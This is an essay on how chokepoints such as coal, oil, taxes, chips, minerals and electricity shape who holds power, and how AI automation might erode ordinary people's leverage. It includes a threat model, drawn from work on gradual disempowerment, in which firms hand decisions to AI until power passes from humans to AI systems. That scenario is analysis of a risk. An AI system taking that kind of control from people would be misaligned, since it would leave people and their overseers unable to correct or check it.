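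Little evidence supports the claim that chokepoints by themselves decide who rules a country. Denmark held one of the best in Europe and still lost to a neighbour with a stronger army and navy. Rulers have also acquired chokepoints by conquest often enough that holding one is weak evidence of how a ruler came to power.

These cases apply to AI only by analogy. A toll station and a frontier model may both be hard to avoid, but the holders of past chokepoints needed sailors, soldiers, farmers or voters, so their history cannot show what a holder could do without such people.

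## What leverage do ordinary people hold, and would automation remove it?

Few people have ever owned a chokepoint such as a strait or a granary, but rulers and employers have needed the work of almost everyone, along with much of their money and knowledge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments and economies roughly in line with what people want. This need can influence governments even when nobody makes a threat. For example, a government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if nobody can vote it out.

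One worker is rarely a chokepoint, because an employer can hire another. A large group becomes a chokepoint when its members stop work together and nobody can replace them. Ordinary people's leverage has therefore depended on being organised as well as being needed.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Just before the First World War, coal supplied 95 per cent of Britain's energy. More than a million men mined it, about a tenth of the country's male workers, according to the reference entry *Coal Mining*. In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) argues that coal gave workers a new kind of political power. Coal travelled from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals to nearly every factory and home, and every stage needed many workers. Miners, railwaymen or dockers could cut off the supply by stopping work.

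Miners used this power often. Between 1881 and 1905, American miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labour reforms. Mitchell argues that decades of such threats helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting the welfare state and votes for all.

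Oil was harder for workers to stop. It comes up under its own pressure, so an oilfield needs fewer people than a coalfield that produces as much energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps move the oil, work that railwaymen did for coal. Oil is also easy to ship across oceans, so a company facing a strike in one country could send its tankers to another. Mitchell reports that American planners justified spending Marshall Plan money, meant for rebuilding Europe, on Middle Eastern oil partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners.

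The timing of democracy only partly fits this account. France gave nearly all men the vote in 1848, and the new German Empire did the same for elections to its parliament in 1871, before the strikes that Mitchell describes. Coal strikes did not always succeed either. Britain's unions called off the General Strike of 1926 after nine days, and the miners, who stayed out for months, went back on the owners' terms.

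Oil workers also found chokepoints they could block. In 1948, Iraqi strikers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline. After two weeks, the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. They set out to march to Baghdad, but the police stopped them and their leaders went to prison. The strikers met every condition for holding a chokepoint except the ability to defend it. Thirty years later, Iranian oil workers cut off the Shah's main source of revenue and helped bring him down.

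In the American coalfields, coal often gave more power to the owners than to the miners. *Company Towns* (Elder 2025) compares coal counties in Appalachia and the Illinois Basin with similar counties elsewhere. Local governments in coal counties fell behind when the industry arrived, and they still collected less tax and spent less on services long after it had declined. A mining company can't move its coal to a county with lower taxes, so it has a strong reason to control the local government. Elder measures what local governments could do, not who could vote, so the results limit Mitchell's argument without refuting it.

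Evidence from many countries supports the importance of workers, but not of coal in particular. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy followed most often when industrial workers led the movement. Peasant movements rarely brought democracy, although peasants grew the food. Dahlum and colleagues credit the workers' unions, parties and international networks, which helped them coordinate. *Striking it Free?* finds that civil resistance campaigns were more likely to succeed when national trade unions took part, and attributes this to both the state's dependence on union members and the unions' local roots. If organisation explains much of the workers' success, workers could keep some of their power after employers stop needing them, though unions are hard to sustain without jobs.

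### Taxes and the rentier state

Governments have needed people's money as well as their work. Many historians think demands for representation in early modern England and France grew out of rulers' attempts to raise taxes. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* found a modern parallel in a large Congolese city. The government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where most people had never paid a formal tax. Only 11.6 per cent of owners there paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere, but the share of people who attended town hall meetings or sent in evaluations of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent.

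People can attend a meeting without influencing a decision, and three-quarters of those who attended were men. ICTD, a tax research centre, also asks whether people respond less to taxes they don't notice, such as those included in shop prices.

A rentier state lives on income from a resource rather than on taxes from its people's work, so it has less need to bargain with them. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. The same was true of exporters of other minerals, but not of other commodities. Ross examined three possible reasons: oil money might let a government keep taxes low and buy support, it might pay for security forces, and it might make a country rich without the social changes that usually accompany growth. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist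 whom Ross quotes, doubted the tax explanation because he thought heavy taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Oil states may differ from other states in many ways unrelated to oil, so Haber and Menaldo looked at how each country changed as its own resource wealth changed. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that oil made countries less democratic.

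Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that each side was partly right. Oil made little difference before the 1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

They attribute the change to who received the money. A handful of Western companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in the developing world took over their own oil industries. The world needed oil in 1960 too, but most rulers of oil countries didn't yet control it. This explanation is plausible, though the gap opened during a worldwide wave of democratisation that oil states may have missed for other reasons, such as foreign support for their rulers. In Latin America, however, oil-rich countries have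 been more democratic than their neighbours on average, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) likewise concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. It doesn't follow that a new source of income would destroy an established democracy. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

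### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the lesson of the rentier state to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues make a closely related argument. Both consider what happens if machines do most work better and more cheaply than people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do nearly all mental work, displaced workers may have nothing harder to move on to. Wages would then fall, and the income would go to whoever owns the machines. Governments would get their revenue by taxing those owners, so they would lose a reason to keep workers educated, healthy and content. Strikes would also stop working, because nobody would need the strikers' labor.

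Pay could rise for some time before it collapses. Suppose one unit of output takes ten tasks, and each task needs one worker unless a machine does it. There are 100 workers. Machines can take over any task, but there are only enough chips and electricity to make 40 units.

| Tasks left to people | Output | Workers needed | What limits output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | Workers |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | Workers |
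| 2 | 40 | 80 | Chips and electricity |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | Chips and electricity |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | Chips and electricity |

Suppose 100 workers make a product, and each unit needs one worker for every task that machines can't do. When machines do half the tasks, each worker produces twice as much. Employers compete for workers, so pay can double. When only two tasks are left, there are enough workers to make 50 units but only enough chips and electricity for 40. Twenty people have no work and offer to do the others' jobs for less, so pay falls and the gains go to the owners of the chips and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages follow the same path, rising at first and collapsing before automation is complete.

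The 40 people who do the last task could still halt all production, much as the miners could. But 60 others would be looking for work, so a strike would succeed only if none of them took the strikers' places.

The two works differ most on who would end up with power. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that many people are already trying to seize power before AI removes the need for ordinary workers. Its main concern is that powerful people and institutions will then stop investing in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think AI's owners could lose control too. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, so each company has a reason to hand over more decisions, even if none wants the final result. Power would then pass from humans to AI systems.

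They also differ on remedies. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they offer some proposals for slowing it. Drago and Laine want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. They also support better institutions, but argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutions alone will not be stable once people have lost their economic value.

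Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites who no longer need workers would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews theories of why democracy arose and concludes that the automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracy most.

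Von Knebel also questions the idea that elites built schools because they needed educated workers. The benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for it. Turning this general need into policy often took parties, unions and voters. If so, the policy would not automatically end once elites no longer needed educated workers.

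### Who gains from what stays scarce?

If AI makes most work cheap, income will tend to go to the owners of things that AI needs and nobody can quickly produce more of. Suppose a household will pay up to $150 for a megawatt-hour of electricity, while a data centre can earn $400 by using it. If there isn't enough for both, the data centre will outbid the household. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could outbid people in this way for energy, land and raw materials, so that some people could not afford necessities even while the economy grew.

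How long such gains last depends on how easily supply can grow. High prices for chips and electricity encourage companies to build more chip factories and power stations, though both take years. Nobody can make much more land. Profits from chips may therefore be temporary, while rents from well-placed land could keep rising. This would fit Domar's analysis of Russia, in which landowners can live comfortably on rent once workers are plentiful.

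About two-thirds of American households own their homes, so a general rise in land values would benefit far more people than a rise in chip profits. Tenants would be worse off in both cases.

### Does local knowledge still protect people?

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could know enough to do so. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty. The people who have it often can't write it down, let alone send it to the capital in time. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people on the spot.

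*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens to this argument when AI can collect such knowledge. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager who owns their café has something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail, so they have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns both.

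Suppose a little extra effort by a manager is worth v when the manager and headquarters run that café together. The same effort is worth λv if headquarters can coordinate it with the other café, and αv if the manager works alone. The parties split the gains by the Shapley value, the same rule that divided the tribute between the ruler and his soldiers. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for the extra effort is

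λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them.

The reward is larger when headquarters owns the cafés if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager working alone can achieve a fifth as much, α is 0.2, and coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

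This changes if each manager's knowledge can't be transferred. A café is then worthless to headquarters without its manager, and owning it gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. Having the managers own the cafés is then always better, as Hayek would have expected. AI undermines this result by turning what the manager knows into data that headquarters can own. Walmart, for example, can use records from its tills to learn things about customers that only a local shopkeeper once knew. AI also lets headquarters analyse far more information than any human planner could.

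Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, but much of it concerns older information technology. They also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

The manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood was a small chokepoint. Once headquarters has that knowledge, it can hire a newcomer and give them the same data. Managers who expect this may keep what they know to themselves, and records of last year's customers won't always show what people want today. A manager could also use AI to keep accounts, find suppliers and study the market, and so achieve much more alone. That would raise α and strengthen the case for local ownership.

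### How much work can AI do now?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find each result at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

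That is very rapid progress on work that takes a professional about 29 hours on average. But the index covers only self-contained projects done on a computer. It leaves out physical work and jobs that require talking to clients or working in a team. A score of 41 per cent also doesn't mean AI can replace 41 per cent of freelancers, because if an employer can't tell in advance which results will be good, someone still has to check all of them and redo the failures.

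Employment studies from 2025 found much smaller effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The two results are compatible if companies first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

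Kulveit and colleagues say workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A narrower official measure, covering only non-farm businesses, fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, its lowest since records began in 1947. AI can explain little of that decline, because most of it happened before 2020. All these figures also date from when the best AI agent could complete only one project in forty, so they are a poor guide to the effects of current models.

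### Where the argument could fail

Many people may still prefer a human nurse, priest or football team even if a machine performed better. This could preserve a lot of jobs but less leverage, because a strike by musicians disappoints their audience, whereas a strike by miners could stop a country's trains. Customers would also need an income from somewhere to pay for human service.

Physical work gives people more leverage, at least for now. Electricians, lorry drivers and power station crews could stop a modern economy, including its data centres. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robotics advances slowly, these workers would keep that leverage for years. But a finished data centre usually employs a few hundred people at most, and its owner can often move the computing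 elsewhere, as oil companies redirected their tankers. If only a few technicians have leverage, they may use it only for themselves.

Governments could also spread the ownership of machines, so that people received profits in place of wages. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Income that depends on a government's decision gives people little bargaining power. Voting shares in a company would give them more say, as long as they kept the shares and the law continued to protect their ownership.

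The vote is the most important exception to the argument, because it doesn't depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Chile's farm workers became more independent when the ballot became secret, although they still needed their landlords for work. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that a state that no longer relied on its citizens would have less reason to respect their votes. At present, a government that ignored an election would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused its orders. Automation could weaken all three threats, but it would not remove them at once, and voters could use them to defend their rights while they last.

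## Who controls the inputs to AI, and how firm is that control?

A company whose AI did nearly all its work would need few employees, but it would still need chips, electricity and refined metals. Other companies and several governments control these inputs. Some could stop an AI developer's growth by refusing to sell, although most would lose a good customer.

### From minerals to models

The supply chain starts with mines and refineries, which produce silicon, copper and small amounts of rarer metals such as gallium. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, known as accelerators, and pay a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The foundry uses light to print billions of tiny switches onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes every machine that can print with it.

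Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Cloud companies then install the accelerators in data centres and rent them to AI developers, who use them to train models and answer users' requests.

Akimitsu scored these layers on the HHI, on which anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

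| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
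| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Concentration generally rises upstream, towards the raw inputs, and the layer that gets the most public attention is the least concentrated. This is partly because some layers are much easier to enter than others. A start-up can rent computing and adapt an open-weight model within weeks, but a competitor to ASML would have to repeat about two decades of development. A new refinery has to compete with established ones that have lower costs. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

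Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI accelerators but reports that one company supplies about 86 per cent of them. That share alone would contribute almost 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares.

### How far to trust the scores

The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from a July 2026 snapshot of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. People who sign up for such a service want to switch between models, so they probably use a wider range of them than regular ChatGPT users do.

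The score also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. When models are grouped by the developer's nationality, the model layer's score rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68, for a score of just over 4,000. By either year's figures, the two countries produce nearly all frontier models.

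Akimitsu scores the minerals by country and the other layers in the table by company, which exaggerates the rise. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so scoring that market by country would give at least 3,969 instead of 1,410. Counting by country makes sense for gallium because one government licenses the Chinese refiners' exports, even if the refiners compete with one another. The rise from models to lithography is more reliable because Akimitsu scores every layer in that part of the chain by company.

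### Higher prices or no supply

Losing the supply of gallium is a greater danger than paying more for it, as Akimitsu points out, and the same is true of the other minerals in AI hardware. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium. If the price of gallium rises a hundredfold, the chip costs $10,099, less than 1 per cent more.

Gallium's low cost also weakens the threat to withhold it. A manufacturer could buy ten years' worth in advance for $10 per chip, so a cut-off does the most harm to buyers who haven't prepared for one.

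Accelerators, unlike gallium, make up much of the cost of AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that servers account for about 60 per cent of the lifetime cost of a very large AI data centre, so a 10 per cent rise in server prices would add about 6 per cent to the total. A dominant chip designer can make a lot of money from high prices while still selling to everyone, whereas a gallium refiner gains little from AI except the ability to threaten to cut off supply. Electricity is the largest running cost of a model but a small part of the total once the hardware is included.

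### Many holders, each with a veto

Different companies and states dominate most of these layers. The Netherlands can refuse ASML permission to export, TSMC can decline an order, and China can withhold refined metals. Any one of them could hold up the production of new accelerators, but none can dictate what developers do with the chips, because the others could refuse to go along.

ASML and TSMC depend on each other. Only a handful of chipmakers buy ASML's EUV machines, so losing TSMC would seriously hurt ASML. If ASML cut TSMC off, TSMC's existing machines would keep running for a while, which would give it time to negotiate.

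The United States comes closest to controlling the whole supply chain, because it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. In 2020 it used this authority to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It also persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Both measures blocked sales, and it would be much harder to make an unwilling foreign company produce something.

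### Who owns the computing capacity?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most. Stead and Hobbs claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures because it would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5 per cent between them. Epoch's estimate is probably more reliable because Epoch tracks the chips themselves.

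Ownership of compute is just as lopsided by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

The companies with the best-known models own little of this hardware. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. A cloud provider could in principle cut off a developer, but each developer rents from more than one provider, and few other customers could use so much compute.

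Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects companies that rent computing power to gain power over those that own it. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese news item, reports his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and newer chips to do three to five times as much per watt. Half of new capacity wouldn't give them a majority of the total, so their share would have to keep rising. The forecast also assumes that the industry adds 30 gigawatts in 2026. In January, all the world's AI chips together needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

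Existing compute quickly loses value as a source of power because the world's total is growing so fast. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an owner with a tenth of the world's compute who bought nothing for a year would be left with about 3 per cent. Control over the supply of new chips therefore matters more than control over existing data centres.

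Nvidia's hold on that supply may be weakening. In January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to just over 15 million Nvidia H100s, the usual yardstick. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of another 2 million in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). This gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia but not to TSMC, which makes both companies' chips.

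### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold China a version called the H800 until the government barred that chip too in October 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models in late 2024.

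American policy has since gone back and forth. The government blocked sales of another reduced-performance chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Restraint has a similar benefit in Clayton and colleagues' model, where a hegemon that limits its demands keeps its customers.

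Smugglers have weakened the controls, but nobody knows by how much. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. That would be about 1 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. His admission is somewhat more credible because it was awkward for his company. Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting them in data centres abroad.

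China has also made progress with its own chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made using older lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip.

The controls have probably limited China's compute more than the quality of its best models. A Chinese company makes the leading open-weight model, which is about three months behind the best public American model. The controls are only part of the reason for China's small share of the world's compute, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

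### Chinese controls on minerals and AI technology

In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned exports of both to the United States in 2024, and Akimitsu notes that the price of gallium outside China then rose sharply.

In April 2025, during a trade war, China also required licences to export several rare earths. Within weeks, some car factories in other countries ran out of rare-earth magnets and stopped production. China announced much wider rules in October, and the United States threatened new tariffs. In November, China suspended the wider rules and its gallium ban for a year, and the United States suspended for a year an extension of its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each government could cut off something the other needed, but doing so invited retaliation.

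China's control over gallium is probably weaker than its control over rare earths, even though gallium has the higher HHI. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could recover it by adding equipment to existing plants. One study that Akimitsu cites estimates that current alumina and zinc production could yield five times as much gallium as the world now makes. Since 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in six countries.

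Rare earths have no such shortcut. China holds about half the known reserves but does 90 per cent of the processing, so most of its advantage comes from plants and expertise that others would need years to build. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, and manufacturers recycle less than 5 per cent of old rare-earth magnets. New processing companies also risk a price war, but a government can protect them by promising to buy their output at a minimum price.

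In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI itself. The draft lists 23 technologies, some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

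These rules could matter a great deal to foreign users, because Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. China can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it could delay or stop the next release, and models quickly become outdated.

### Is compute the real bottleneck?

The argument that a few companies can control AI through compute holds only if rivals can't make up for having fewer chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts some doubt on that condition. In it, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal measurements of its models' progress. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the article. Anthropic trained most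 of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier.

By current standards, 10^26 operations is a small amount of computing. An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so about 30,000 of them could reach 10^26 in a hundred days. That many chips would be 0.2 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, and quite a few companies and governments could afford them.

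"Most" leaves room for exceptions, though, and Anthropic's strongest models may have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI, points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The highest estimate for any model in Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That estimate comes from outside OpenAI, and Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind its own models.

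Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use large amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. If a developer spends 19 units of compute on experiments and 1 on the final training run, a rival who has to discover the same method needs 20 units, but one who can read about it needs only 1. Compute is therefore a much stronger chokepoint against developers trying to find new methods than against those willing to wait and copy them.

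Followers may still need a lot of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A small laboratory that tested such a method might see almost no benefit and abandon it.

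### Three months behind the frontier

Open-weight models are the main alternative for people whom the leading developers refuse to serve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by counting back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

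The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at earlier releases ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, with no obvious trend.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a slightly longer estimate, using a different method. It compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. The task length that closed models can handle doubles about every five and a half months, so open models were 4.4 months behind.

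Both estimates leave out models that developers have not released. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored higher on the company's capability index than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The best open model may therefore be about five months behind what the leading companies can use internally.

A three-month lag considerably limits a developer's power over most customers. A company that loses access to the best model can switch to one about as good as the best of three months earlier, which is often good enough. Even some dangerous abilities are now ones that no developer can withhold. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But three months could be decisive in a war or a race to make the next discovery, especially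 if AI speeds up AI research.

### Running a copied model

Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so just loading the model takes 14 of them, which a university could manage but few households could.

The gap becomes much larger when people want to use many copies at once. Suppose one chip can support ten AI workers. A group with a copied model and 1,000 chips can run 10,000 workers, while a company with the same model and a million chips can run ten million. The company can then write a thousand times as much software or run a thousand times as many experiments. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, likewise concludes that open weights make the market easier to enter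 but don't end its dependence on advanced chips and large cloud platforms.

Most users don't have to own the chips. Fireworks, which runs open models for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Any host can offer the same open model, so a customer who has a dispute with one host can move to another. But all hosts need accelerator chips, and a government that controlled the supply of these chips could restrict every host at once.

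New chips also improve faster at running AI agents than their raw speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anyone limited to old chips by poverty or export controls will therefore fall behind faster in running models than their raw computing capacity suggests.

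### Electricity and places to build

Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 per cent. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Akimitsu gives electricity no HHI, a measure of market concentration, because the problem is slow approval and construction, which no single company controls. Utilities usually can't refuse customers at will, but a long wait for a connection can have much the same effect.

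The electricity shortages are local. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide enough generation or storage to cover their own maximum demand. In West London, where a cluster of data centres had taken up much of the grid's spare capacity, some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. The London grid served customers in the order they applied, so the data centres gained priority over later housing projects without outbidding them.

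Local institutions can sometimes set terms for data centres. Marciniak describes how, in February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval for a Google data centre in Santiago because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google withdrew its design and said a new one would use air cooling instead.

A court, regulator or town council can delay a particular data centre, but the company can usually build the next one somewhere else. Places competing for the investment have a reason to accept terms that others refused. They would have more leverage if they agreed on common conditions, at least until developers could supply their own power, as some already do by installing gas turbines beside their data centres.

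## Could a few people come to hold several chokepoints at once?

Different people have usually controlled money, force, information and public office, so anyone planning something outrageous has needed several of them to cooperate. Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police, but he still had to bribe judges, politicians and television owners separately, and one cable channel he hadn't bribed helped to bring him down.

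Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs a general, a judge, a broadcaster and a banker to help. Each has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 24 per cent. If one person holds all four positions, it is 70 per cent. In practice, people in such positions watch one another, as officers do during a coup, so the chance that four separate people all agree would probably lie between these two figures.

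Separate holders can also obstruct useful activity, as the lords along the Rhine obstructed trade when each set his own toll. People may therefore welcome someone who combines several powers and gets things done. But when the holders are separate, a person who falls out with one can turn to another. The Soviet state employed almost everyone and controlled housing and publishing. Leon Trotsky wrote from exile in the 1930s that opposition in such a country meant "death by slow starvation".

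Soviet leaders held all this power through other people, who could take it away. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office with the help of the KGB. Advanced AI might do the work of soldiers, analysts, journalists and officials for a single owner, who would then need far fewer colleagues. The owner would still need, for example, factories to build drones and an audience that trusts what it hears.

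### Turning one kind of power into another

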